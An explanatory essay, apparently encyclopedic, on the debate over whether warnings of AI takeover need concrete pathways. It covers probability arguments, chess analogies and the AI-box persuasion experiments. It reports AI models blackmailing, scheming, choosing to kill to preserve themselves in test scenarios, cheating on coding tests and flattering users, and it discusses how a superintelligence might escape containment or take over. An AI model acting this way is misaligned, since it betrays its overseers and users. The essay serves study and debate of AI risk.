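# The specificity dilemma in writing concrete AI takeover scenarios

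## What is the specificity dilemma?

The specificity dilemma is that critics object to warnings that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could take control from humanity, whether or not the warnings describe how it would happen. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the case for catastrophe in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes no checkable predictions. Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, complains that AI 2027, a detailed story of how such a catastrophe might unfold, is "a house of improbable longshots".

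Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating labour with AI. They criticise Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in the book that superintelligent machines built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies' claims, criticises a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025.

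The critics are writing about different texts, so they do not contradict each other, but their objections are hard to satisfy together. The obvious way to fix a claim that seems too vague is to add detail, which makes the story less probable. Removing the detail makes the claim vague again.

### The terms

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not anyone dies. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. A pathway is a particular sequence of events that would lead to a takeover. A scenario is a narrative that follows one pathway in detail, with actors, events and often dates. The core claim is the general thesis that a scenario illustrates, for example that superintelligence built with present methods would probably take over.

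A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. "An AI system will take over by the end of 2030" is falsifiable, because it would be false if no takeover had happened by then. "An AI system will take over some day" is much harder to test, since someone who believes it can always say that it hasn't happened yet.

### One story and the general claim

Elementary probability settles part of the dispute. Write C for the event that an AI takeover happens, and S for a scenario in which it happens along one particular pathway. Whenever S happens, C happens too, but C can also happen in other ways. So, with P standing for probability,

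P(S) ≤ P(C).

Now suppose that S₁, S₂ and so on up to Sₙ are all the ways in which a takeover could come about, described so that no two of them can both occur. Then

P(C) = P(S₁) + P(S₂) + … + P(Sₙ).

A written scenario is one term of this sum. The total is at least as large as that term, but the term alone doesn't show how much larger.

A comparison of two firms illustrates the point. One is insolvent, and an accountant puts its chance of closing within the year at 60 percent. Any exact story of how it closes is far less likely. The main customer might leave in March, the bank refuse a new loan in April and the staff walk out in June, but the customer might instead leave in May, the bank might act first, or the owner might give up. Each version has a chance of perhaps 1 percent. The other firm is healthy and has a 2 percent chance of closing, half of which comes from the possibility that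 the finance director empties the accounts and disappears. Each firm now has a failure story with a 1 percent chance, but the first firm is thirty times as likely to fail. A lender who knew only the two stories and their probabilities could not tell which firm was safer.

A low P(S) therefore does not show that P(C) is low. A critic who finds an implausible step in a takeover story has a reason to doubt that story, but must still address the other pathways. A vivid S does not show that P(C) is high either, even if readers strongly feel that it does. Marcus worries about this second error, remarking that people love concrete scenarios but are not so good at estimating probabilities from them. He mostly avoids the first error. He thinks the plot of AI 2027 has almost no chance of coming true as written, but he still holds that society is badly unprepared for superhuman AI and that machines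 turning on people is possible, though "very far from certain".

The core claim is usually that if someone builds superintelligence with present methods, it would probably take over. A dated scenario can fail because superintelligence arrives ten years late or never arrives, but neither outcome counts against this conditional claim. A fair comparison has to assume in both cases that someone builds superintelligence with present methods. If B is that assumption, S is the scenario and C is the core claim, then P(S | B) ≤ P(C | B), where the vertical bar means "given that". Much of the apparent disagreement over whether AI would take over is about how soon anyone could build such a system.

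Because a single story does so little to determine P(C), the estimate has to rest on something else. The accountant reached 60 percent without listing any stories. She looked at the books and saw that the firm owed more than it could earn, which underlies nearly every way it might close. An argument for the core claim needs a similar fact, one that makes many pathways likely at once. An objection to the core claim, rather than to one story, has to rule out something that most of the pathways need.

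### Intelligence and power

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, contains such an objection. They compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and expect its effects to unfold over decades. They accept that AI capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely, but they dispute that a loss of control follows from this.

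Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the effects of AI depend on power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment", rather than on intelligence. People often picture intelligence as a single scale, with animals low down, humans higher and future AI unimaginably far above, but Kapoor and Narayanan reply that nobody has defined it well enough to rank species this way. Human biology has changed little since prehistoric times, yet modern people can alter the planet's climate because of accumulated knowledge and technology. In that sense, Kapoor and Narayanan write, modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with their ancestors.

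Kapoor and Narayanan then divide the worry about takeover into two steps. Greater capability may give AI systems greater power, and greater power may lead to a loss of control. Those who expect superintelligence doubt that anyone could keep a sufficiently capable system from acquiring dangerous amounts of power, so they focus on alignment, the attempt to ensure that a powerful system would not act against human interests. Kapoor and Narayanan take the opposite position and would focus on keeping capability from turning into power.

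Kapoor and Narayanan think this is feasible because of the world around the AI system. In a later guide to the essay on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they write that many of the limits on AI's power are external to the systems, and should be, so that a system could not escape them by improving its own design. They argue that organisations hand over consequential decisions only to systems that have already proved reliable in less critical work, so a system that interpreted instructions in dangerously literal ways would fail long before it controlled anything important. They also argue that people become more capable as their tools improve, and they see no useful sense of the word "intelligent" in which AI is more intelligent than people working with the help of AI. They concede that machines win at chess, where speed of calculation is decisive, but they think few real tasks resemble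 chess. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people with simple tools at forecasting elections and other geopolitical events, because chance limits how accurate such forecasts can be and good forecasters are already close to that limit.

On Kapoor and Narayanan's account, a superintelligent AI would still have to turn its capability into power, against resistance from institutions and rival users of the same technology. A warning that goes straight from "superintelligent" to "in control" leaves out the pathway by which this would happen. Someone who thinks that intelligence brings power with it can treat that pathway as a detail, but whether capability would become power is the point in dispute.

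### The charge of omnipotence

The word "superintelligence" can hide that skipped step. Suppose "superintelligent" means "able to reach any goal". A critic objects that the system would depend on electricity and factories that people run, or that people would notice and intervene. "It would find a way" answers both objections, and any other, because a system that failed to find a way would by definition not be superintelligent. Since the reply works equally well against every objection, it carries no information. The critic can still doubt that anyone could ever build such a system. AI as Normal Technology calls superintelligence "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined".

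It is easy to confuse intelligence with power, and Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, describes doing so himself in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (Patel, 2026). He told someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains, which is close to a standard definition in AI research. The other person answered that, by that measure, the most intelligent people alive would be Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concluded that he had defined power. He observes that physicists are not running the world. Political leaders have power because a great many people accept their authority and cooperate with them. Patel argues that training AI systems to be very good at coding and other valuable tasks need not make them good at gaining power, though he does not deny that an AI system could seek it.

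One reader commented on Patel's essay that the comparison with individual humans is misleading, because an AI system could run as thousands of nearly identical copies that pursue the same goals, and could in principle combine a great physicist's grasp of theory with a politician's feel for people. Patel's own evidence gives this reply some support, since a population of cooperating AI systems looks more like a nation than a lone physicist. He notes that a person's measured intelligence is only modestly related to their income, while a nation's is strongly related to how well the nation does, and he attributes Britain's empire partly to its large supply of inventors.

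The strength of the charge depends on how a writer uses the word "superintelligence". *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*, by the blogger internetofbugs, attacks the idea and quotes Yudkowsky and Soares's description of artificial superintelligence as "smarter than any living human, smarter than humanity collectively". That is an enormous advantage but not omnipotence, so under a definition of this kind, "it would find a way" is a prediction about the world that could turn out false. It needs evidence or argument that such a large advantage in thinking would turn into power even against determined opposition.

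The argument about deception depends on what "superintelligent" means. Kapoor and Narayanan say their opponents believe a superintelligent system could easily defeat any attempt to find out whether it was only pretending to share human aims. They regard deception as an engineering problem and list advantages that inspectors have, such as being able to examine the system's internals and use other AI systems to help. That list is irrelevant if "superintelligent" already means "undetectable when it lies". But if it means "far better at cognitive tasks", the list deserves an answer, which might be that the system understands its own workings better than its inspectors do, or that the AI helpers are untrustworthy too.

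Sceptics can also rely too heavily on definitions. When Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI with people helped by AI, every gain in the AI's ability also counts as a gain for the people. That is fair as long as the AI helps them. In a takeover, by definition, it does not, so the comparison alone cannot show that a takeover would fail.

Kapoor and Narayanan also decline to be specific about the future. In the *AI as Normal Technology* guide, they recount that the AI 2027 team asks them what the world will look like in 2027, hears that it will look much like 2025, and then presses them about 2035 or 2045. They answer that forecasting by scenario is "only a meaningful activity within" the AI 2027 team's worldview. They think that human choices and institutions leave radically different futures open, including the one in AI 2027, and that nobody knows enough to describe any of them in detail.

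### Three questions that run together

Arguments about takeover stories often go wrong because one person asks whether the core claim can be tested, another asks how probable a given story is, and a third asks what the story is for.

The core claim can be tested without a story. The insolvent firm's accounts can confirm or refute the accountant's diagnosis months before the firm closes, even if nobody knows which creditor will act first. Similarly, Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about the weaker systems that come before a hostile superintelligence. They say it would be unreasonable to demand an actual hostile superintelligence as proof.

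The formulas above relate probabilities to one another, but applying them to a particular story requires estimates for its events, and those are hard to find. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that anyone can supply them for catastrophic AI risk, because there is no set of similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They point to a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median forecasting specialist put it at 0.38 percent. Groups whose estimates of a broad outcome differ about eightfold are unlikely to agree on the chance of one specific route to it.

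Whether it matters that a scenario is unlikely depends on its purpose. A fire drill may suppose that a fire has started in the second-floor kitchen, and nobody objects that the kitchen is an unlikely place. Lunt's *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a rival set of forecasts, opens by quoting Alexander on a similar purpose for AI 2027. He said its authors wanted something "concrete and detailed enough that people will say no, that's totally wrong", and then write their own version. By that standard, Lunt's disagreement counts as a success. Marcus calls the scenario masterful as an exercise in vividness and "dead on arrival" as a scientific analysis. But its authors also described it as their "best guess" about what the future might look like, so they should expect to be asked how likely it is.

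## Why do some writers refuse to say how an AI would win?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone, but they will not commit to an account of how. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes a story about an AI called Sable, but they put little weight on it. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, a page on the book's website, they write that they chose the setup because it was plausible and easy to write, and that any guess about the exact path is likely to be wrong. Writers who decline to describe a pathway usually say that nobody could foresee it, that critics would mistake an example for the whole argument, or that publishing a workable one would be dangerous.

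### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky set out the argument from prediction in *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. He asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, is a better player than another grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky plays too badly to tell their moves apart. To guess either man's next move, he could only pick the one that looked best to him, so his guess would be the same for both. His belief that Kasparov is better changes only the result he expects. He puts more probability on final positions in which Kasparov has won, and a draw or a loss would be evidence against his belief.

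His everyday example is a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He cannot predict a single turn, but he can predict that they will arrive, and he would be just as confident if the friend lived across town and took completely different streets. He needs to know only that the friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city well enough.

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, argues that people cannot predict a superintelligence's exact moves. Anyone who could predict exactly where the chess computer Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Likewise, anyone who could list a superintelligence's moves in advance would have to be as capable as the superintelligence. A stronger mind may also know facts that a weaker one doesn't. For example, someone from the eleventh century who saw a sketch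 of an air conditioner would not recognise it as a way to cool a house. Yudkowsky and Soares give a shorter version of the argument on the book's website, in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*. They could not predict the moves of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, but they could easily predict that it would beat them.

They call an outcome of this sort an "easy call", meaning that people can predict it without knowing the route. A "hard call" is a prediction about the route itself, such as which technical breakthrough comes first. The blogger Quirk quotes two of the book's examples in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*. Nobody knows which numbers you will choose for tomorrow's lottery or which will come up, but you will almost certainly not win. Nobody could calculate where each molecule of an ice cube will be ten minutes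 after you drop it into hot water, but the ice will melt.

Yudkowsky and Soares apply this to AI with a general rule: "When almost all pathways have the same endpoint, that endpoint is predictable." In *Resources for Part II*, also on the book's website, they accept that their own story, like any single path, is unlikely to come true. They sketch three other openings to show how different the path could be. In the first, a breakthrough in memory or learning produces a much more general kind of AI. In the second, progress stalls for years until somebody finds a better algorithm. In the third, there is no breakthrough, and AI spreads gradually through the economy until AI systems acting together could push humanity aside.

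They also think a true account of the future would make a worse story. A listener in 1925, who had probably never driven a car or seen a refrigerator, would have found an accurate description of social media and obesity confusing and hard to believe. So a writer who wants to be believed has to leave out the strangest parts of the real future.

The Deep Blue argument shows only that a weak player cannot predict which moves a much stronger player will choose. The weak player may still be able to name some moves that would win. A beginner can often spot a checkmate in one, even in a game where a grandmaster would have found a more elegant win ten moves earlier. A critic who asks for one pathway that would work is asking for less than a forecast, so the argument does not justify refusing to give one.

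### When an example becomes the target

Yudkowsky has described one way an AI could win. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists his reasons for expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities, to kill everyone. Its second point is that a sufficiently capable system with some channel to the outside world would have little difficulty becoming overwhelmingly powerful without relying on human infrastructure. His usual example is nanotechnology, meaning machinery built at the scale of molecules. He presents this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, and thinks it might well do something better that no human has thought of.

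Critics attacked the example. Yudkowsky recalls that some of them used to ask how he knew that even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold. He says he has heard this less often since AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A week after *AGI Ruin* appeared, a reply called *Contra EY* discussed the nanotechnology passage and complained that Yudkowsky was not very interested in exactly how AGI would destroy humanity.

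A later essay, *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, examined whether the technology in the example was feasible. One reader objected that it almost entirely ignored the concerns about AI and looked instead at what human researchers might achieve in the near term. The author replied that the essay had never claimed to be "a conclusive debunking of AI risk as a whole". Even when a critic addresses only the example, readers can take the criticism as an attack on the whole case for AI risk, which helps explain why people stop giving examples.

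But critics are sometimes right to attack the example. Yudkowsky wrote that what is physically possible with nanotechnology is enough "to carry the point", which makes the example part of his evidence. If that kind of nanotechnology were impossible, his claim that a superintelligence could do without human infrastructure would need other support. A writer who wants an example only as an illustration can say so beforehand and give the evidence separately.

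### The danger of a working recipe

An online forum post, *AI as a natural disaster*, gives the security reason as a thought experiment. Suppose a text correctly explains how to kill everyone. If one person in a hundred is malicious or foolish enough to use it, showing it to a single stranger carries a 1 percent chance of human extinction. It is therefore sensible to keep the text from as many people as possible.

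The security reason is in tension with the argument from prediction, since a writer who cannot foresee the pathway has no recipe to hide. Both can be true only if they concern different pathways. Nobody may be able to guess the plan a superintelligence would choose, while a cruder plan might be within human reach and worth keeping quiet about. The security reason doesn't justify hiding a plan that only a superintelligence could carry out, because that plan is of little use to a human criminal. It doesn't require complete silence about the cruder plan either, because a writer can name the kind of attack and leave out the method.

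Yudkowsky cited both security and a fear of nitpicking when he kept the AI-box experiments secret in 2002. Some people had proposed keeping a powerful AI on a sealed computer, able only to exchange messages with its makers, until they were convinced it was safe. They said they could not imagine anything it could write that would persuade them to release it. Yudkowsky offered to play the AI in a private text chat of at least two hours, with one of these people as the "gatekeeper", and to pay a small sum if the gatekeeper did not let him out. He played Nathan Russell for 10 dollars in March 2002 and David McFadzean for 20 dollars in July. Both released him, McFadzean after about four hours, according to an email Yudkowsky sent soon afterwards.

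Yudkowsky wrote down the full rules only after the second game, though he says he followed the rules for the AI player in both games. The person playing the AI may not offer the gatekeeper anything of real-world value, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing that the AI is released does not count. The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including simply refusing to be convinced, but has to keep talking until time runs out. Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree.

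When a member of the mailing list asked to see the conversations, Yudkowsky refused. He expected readers of the transcript to insist that the same words would never have worked on them. People who did not know how he had persuaded the gatekeeper would find it harder to think they were immune. He added that he did not want anyone else to know "the human root password", comparing words that could persuade a person to the password that gives an administrator full control of a computer.

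The experiments had a narrow purpose. Yudkowsky wrote in another email that they were meant to refute people who say they cannot imagine being persuaded. The results are some evidence against them, because if a human can talk his way out in a few hours, a gatekeeper's failure to imagine a persuasive argument is poor evidence that none exists.

The AI-box games show little about how often persuasion would work. According to the encyclopedia article *AI-box experiment*, Yudkowsky later played three more games and lost two, and he calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". In his essay *Shut up and do the impossible*, he quotes some doubters. One said he could type "No" every few minutes while reading other web pages, and another wondered whether the tests were faked. Because the transcripts are secret, outsiders can't answer these doubts or judge whether the argument that worked in a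 game for 10 dollars would also work on a guard in a real laboratory. Secrecy protects the result from fair criticism as well as unfair, which is one reason opponents call this kind of silence unscientific.

### How far the chess comparison reaches

Chess players have a formula for predicting results without predicting moves. The Elo system gives each player a rating based on past games. If D is the stronger player's rating minus the weaker player's, then the stronger player's expected score per game is

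expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Between equal players D is 0 and the expected score is 0.5. With a gap of 400 points it is 1/1.1, or about 91 percent, and with a gap of 800 points it is 1/1.01, or about 99 percent. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives Stockfish a rating of 3700, over 800 points above the highest that any human has reached, and puts its theoretical odds against Magnus Carlsen at his peak at 100 to 1. Carlsen's one point would almost certainly come from two draws.

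The formula contains nothing about openings, tactics or positions, so it is path-free prediction in its purest form. It works because chess meets four conditions:

- The rules are fixed, and both sides keep to them.
- The two sides start with equal forces.
- The ratings rest on a measured record of many games.
- Everybody knows what each player is trying to achieve.

Equal forces are the easiest condition to test, because chess players have long evened out mismatches by having the stronger side start with pieces missing. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, used this to answer Robert Miles, who had compared humanity fighting an AGI to an amateur playing a grandmaster and thought it pointless to go into the details of such a fight. Titotal was rated about 1100, which by the rating formula gave roughly one chance in 1.3 million against Stockfish 14, though such estimates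 are crude when the gap is that large. Without its queen, Stockfish lost nearly every game. Titotal won by avoiding large blunders and exchanging pieces at every opportunity, which made the extra queen count for more and left Stockfish fewer ways to set traps. When Stockfish was missing only a rook, titotal needed about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to win.

The essay *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* uses arithmetic to reach a similar conclusion. It estimates that the chess program AlphaZero has a rating of about 3500 and that each pawn is worth about 200 rating points. A queen is worth nine or ten pawns, so AlphaZero without its queen should play at around 1500, and a grandmaster rated 2500 should easily beat it.

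Volunteers have since tested that kind of arithmetic by building versions of another program, Leela Chess Zero, to play with pieces missing. They trained these versions against a model of how humans play, so they are good at exploiting human mistakes. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, a 2025 report from the Leela Chess Zero project, describes slow games in which strong club players and masters started a rook ahead. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess*, a 2026 report from the project, describes fast games in which the program started without its queen and its opponent without a knight, with a $300 prize for the first player to win more games than he lost over 30 in a row.

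| Human side | Program plays without | Thinking time per player | Human wins, draws and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| titotal, rated about 1100, against Stockfish | queen | not fixed | lost 1 game of 10 |
| titotal, against Stockfish | rook | not fixed | first win after about 50 games |
| Jerusalem players, average 2166, against Leela | rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 5 wins, 8 draws, 18 losses |
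| Grandmasters from the world's top 50, average 2714, against Leela | rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 9 wins, 11 draws, 39 losses |
| Jeffery Xiong, an elite grandmaster, against Leela | queen, in exchange for a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 20 points to 14 |

The arithmetic estimate of 1500 was hundreds of points too low. According to the Jerusalem report, a human needs to be close to the level of an international master, the title below grandmaster, just to break even in fast games against Leela without its queen. Several grandmasters tried the queen-for-knight challenge, but only Xiong made a winning score. In Jerusalem, nobody won a game with an extra rook unless a computer check rated his moves at least 97 percent accurate.

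Time mattered about as much as skill. The elite grandmasters won 15 percent of their fast games against Leela when it played without a rook. The Jerusalem players were rated nearly 550 points lower but had an hour and a half each, and they won 16 percent. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who reported on the queen-for-knight challenge, was sure that Leela's results would get worse with every extra minute. Casual online games probably make Leela look stronger than it is, because *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder game. The Jerusalem organisers offered prize money to make sure everyone played seriously.

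So the stronger player wins only up to a certain handicap, which depends on how well the stronger side exploits mistakes and how long the weaker side has to think. Anyone who uses chess to predict a takeover therefore has to say something about the AI's starting position, which is already part of a pathway. As titotal points out, an AI system that people discover early would face the world's armies while it still needed humans for electricity and servers.

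Defenders of the chess comparison answer that the AI would choose when the conflict begins. One commenter on titotal's essay wrote that a hostile AGI would not reveal itself at its weakest, and that humans would learn of the conflict only after it had made sure of winning. Another argued that the AI would be so fast that humans would be like plants by comparison. If the Leela games are any guide, a large speed advantage would matter a great deal. But both answers rely on assumptions about secrecy and timing that chess does not support, and in titotal's scenario the secrecy fails.

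The real world lacks the fixed rules of a board game, and defenders think this helps their case. Yudkowsky notes that even a perfect player can only draw at tic-tac-toe against a human who knows the basic strategies, because the game is small enough for humans to play perfectly too. A commenter on the AlphaZero essay suggests comparing tic-tac-toe with chess, and then chess with the much larger game of Go, before drawing conclusions about the real world. The more possibilities a game has, the more room a superior player has to find something the opponent missed. The success of titotal's method of exchanging pieces fits this, since each exchange makes the game smaller. And titotal concedes that secret information, new technology and betrayal would all favour the more intelligent side. But humans also gain options when there are no rules, such as cutting the power or setting a less intelligent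 AI they control against the rogue one.

Nobody can calculate the formula's D for a takeover either, because there are no past contests between humanity and a superintelligence. Defenders can say that they don't need an exact figure if the gap is large enough, but titotal overcame a gap of more than 2,400 points with the advantage of a queen. Defenders have a stronger reply when critics point to the weaknesses of present AI. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence* shows a position that any beginner can see is a draw, but that Stockfish rates as winning for White. Stockfish still beats everyone in even games, so an AI system could presumably win a contest for control while failing at some things people find easy.

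Yudkowsky's analogies also depend on a known aim. He writes that he can predict Kasparov's result because he knows what Kasparov is trying to do, and that he trusts his friend to get him to the airport because the friend wants him to catch the flight. He does not know what a superintelligence would want, so he and Soares instead rely on the claim that nearly every aim, like nearly every pathway, would lead to the same result for humanity.

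### Do almost all pathways share an endpoint?

The forum post *MIRI's "The Problem" hinges on diagnostic dilution* describes an error that could undermine such a claim. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, and *The Problem* is its summary of the case for extinction. The post opens with a joke about estimating how many children a stranger has. The answer is a non-negative whole number that fits into 32 bits of computer memory. Over 99.9 percent of such numbers are larger than a million, so by the joke's reasoning the stranger very probably has more than a million children.

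In general terms, someone knows a fact X and wants the probability of an outcome A. They infer a vaguer fact Y from X, see that A is very likely given Y, and wrongly conclude that A is likely given X. In the example, X is that the number counts someone's children, and Y is that it is a 32-bit number. The mistake is to ignore X, which was the useful information, after inferring Y.

The author finds the same error in MIRI's argument. An AI that builds football stadiums by itself would deal with unreliable suppliers, negotiate over planning permission and weigh costs, so it would behave like a system with goals. According to the thesis of instrumental convergence, systems with very different goals tend to seek the same means, including removing anything that threatens them. This suggests that the stadium builder would probably try to eliminate threats, including humans, but the author can imagine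 it doing the whole job without eliminating anyone. In the author's view, the frightening conclusion comes from reasoning about goal-directed systems in general and ignoring the specific job this one does.

The post's objection also applies to pathways, though the post does not discuss them. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 futures a writer can imagine end in disaster. We can infer little about the chance of disaster from that count without knowing how likely each future is, because companies and governments do not pick futures at random. We can confidently predict that a lottery ticket will lose and an ice cube will melt because we know the probabilities. Every ticket has the same tiny chance of winning, and physics shows that the ice has melted in almost all arrangements of the molecules. Nobody has comparable probabilities for ways of developing AI.

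The post drew several replies. One commenter worked out how large the error can be. Write Aᶜ for "A does not happen". If everything that is X is also Y, then

P(X | Y) ≤ P(Aᶜ | Y) / P(Aᶜ | X).

Suppose that 99 percent of all goal-directed systems would try to eliminate threats, but only half of the systems that do long and useful work would. The useful systems can then make up at most 0.01/0.5, or 2 percent, of the goal-directed ones. Inferring how useful systems behave from how goal-directed systems behave in general therefore goes badly wrong only if the useful ones are a rare exception, as when someone reports a tiger and the staff prepare for an ordinary cat. The commenter thinks that systems which carry out long projects are the standard example of goal-directed systems. The author replied that any particular kind of useful behaviour is a tiny part of everything that goal-directed systems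 might do, so useful systems could easily be that rare. The inequality is correct, but the dispute still depends on which systems are typical, and nobody has measured that.

Other commenters objected to the stadium example. One wrote that people already know how to build stadiums and can check the result, whereas anyone who wanted a superintelligence would want it for tasks that humans cannot do or check. The author thinks that eliminating a disease, for instance, would be a larger project of the same kind, made up of excellent science, negotiation and office politics. Another commenter pointed out that developers are bad at giving AI systems the goals they intend, so the AI might have learned to build stadiums whether or not the law allows it. The author answered that the example assumes only that the AI builds stadiums and leaves its goals open.

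The author sees two ways to repair MIRI's argument. The first is that an AI that has to work while rivals attack it would need to deal with threats, which the author considers a legitimate worry. The second is that any sufficiently intelligent system with some goals might pick up the habits of goal-directed systems in general. The author doubts this, partly from experience with coding models that cheated on tests but never tried to talk users into easier tasks. Those models were from the Claude 4 generation, in 2025, and later systems may behave differently. Either way, the argument needs an extra premise about the AI systems people will actually build.

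Yudkowsky and Soares do offer premises to support their claim that almost all pathways end in ruin. They write that the arguments in Part I of their book "are what ultimately carry the case", and they invite readers who dislike their story to write an equally detailed one in which everything goes well. In their experience, the AI in those stories is either unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. If AI is as hard to align and as powerful as they argue, then most pathways do end in ruin. But a critic who doubts either premise has no reason to accept their claim, however many pathways they describe.

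## Is a takeover claim without a pathway unfalsifiable?

Yudkowsky and Soares predict that a superintelligence would win but not how, so nobody can check their forecast step by step. Some critics conclude that it is unfalsifiable, or too vague to use. They can mean at least four different things:

- No possible observation could refute the claim.
- The claim predicts nothing that people could check before the catastrophe.
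- Its supporters reinterpret it whenever events surprise them.
- It gives nobody any guidance about what to do.

The core claim is falsifiable in the literal sense. If someone built a superintelligence with present methods and people were still running their own affairs decades later, the claim that it would probably take over would look badly wrong. But running this experiment would be a terrible idea, because if the claim is true, the experimenters would probably lose control of the future. Barnett and colleagues do not ask for it. They call Yudkowsky and Soares's work "fundamentally untestable", but their main objection is that it makes no predictions about weaker systems, which in their view makes the theory "functionally unfalsifiable".

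Barnett had already complained in 2024 that MIRI researchers rarely made new predictions about the period before a catastrophe. He argued that anyone whose understanding of AI justifies great confidence about the end should be able to use it to predict something sooner. In the 2025 essay, Barnett and colleagues also object that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models, or predict that AI with today's abilities would be easy to make friendly, yet have maintained that their theory fit the evidence all along.

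Dubber and Lazar (2025) take the danger seriously, but they write in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that AI safety researchers mostly show that a catastrophe is conceivable, which doesn't help anyone decide how to act. They criticize Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors, among others. Bengio's group warns that a superintelligence with the wrong objectives could clash with human interests, but Dubber and Lazar object that the group doesn't specify how such a system would cause large-scale damage.

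### Mechanize's argument

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that current training methods produce AI systems with preferences very unlike human ones, and that sufficiently powerful systems would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. They compare training to evolution. It would have been hard to predict that humans would evolve to enjoy ice cream, and they think it is just as hard to predict what a trained AI system will want once it has more power.

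Barnett and colleagues looked for experimental evidence in the chapter that makes this argument. They found an 800-word dialogue between two aliens watching Earth and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary company training an AI called Mink, but almost no research on real systems. The book's online appendix comes closer. It lists six kinds of behaviour as signs of "alien drives":

- Claude Opus 4, a model made by the company Anthropic, blackmailed, schemed and left itself messages.
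- Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves, in a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic had constructed.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced wildly antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis or suicide.

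Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this behaviour is recognisably human. People cheat, flatter and blackmail, and Hitler was a real person. They think the list fits a theory of "human drives" better than a theory of alien ones. They also say that such behaviour is rare. Yudkowsky and Soares, they say, favour making humans more intelligent, and they argue that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should presumably accept superintelligent AI systems that are morally similar to humans.

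Barnett and colleagues think Yudkowsky and Soares's theory most naturally predicts that AI systems would plot to kill everyone. They point out that millions of people talk to these systems every day, often in situations unlike anything in the training data, yet rarely if ever catch one doing so. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a chatbot's friendliness reveals little about its goals, because the company trained it until it behaved that way. Many goals could lead a system to act friendly, and they think most of those goals would end in disaster if a powerful system pursued them hard.

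The essay's best-known analogy responds to this answer. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be generous, or she might be planning to poison everyone. The poisoning theory is implausible without specific evidence that she wants to kill her colleagues, even if most of the possible goals behind sharing cookies are not generous. Barnett and colleagues think the theory that AI systems that act friendly are secretly hostile is implausible for the same reason.

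Barnett and colleagues also think that training an AI is more like human learning than like evolution. Evolution can select only genes, which hold little information compared with a brain and nothing that an animal learns during its life. AI developers use gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to the numbers that determine a neural network's behaviour. Similarly, a child who grows up where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will very probably come to think so too. On this view, developers mostly get what they train for, and can fix the exceptions as they find them. They point out that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company kept releasing models and patching the problems it saw. They expect a long middle period in which AI systems, like Microsoft today, are hard to switch off but far from able to conquer the world.

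### How much does good behaviour show?

The cookie analogy is persuasive, but the poisoning theory is perfectly falsifiable, since a laboratory could test the cookies. People dismiss it because they have seen a great many colleagues bring food to work and almost never heard of one who poisoned it. A standard rule of probability, Bayes' theorem, separates this kind of background knowledge from the evidence of the moment. Let H be a hypothesis and E a piece of evidence. Then

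odds of H after seeing E = odds of H before × P(E | H) / P(E | not H).

Suppose someone gives a 10 percent probability, or odds of 1 to 9, to the hypothesis that present training methods produce systems that would take over if they could. An observation that is equally likely whether or not the hypothesis is true should leave her estimate at 10 percent. An observation that is three times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false should raise the odds to 3 to 9, or a probability of 25 percent.

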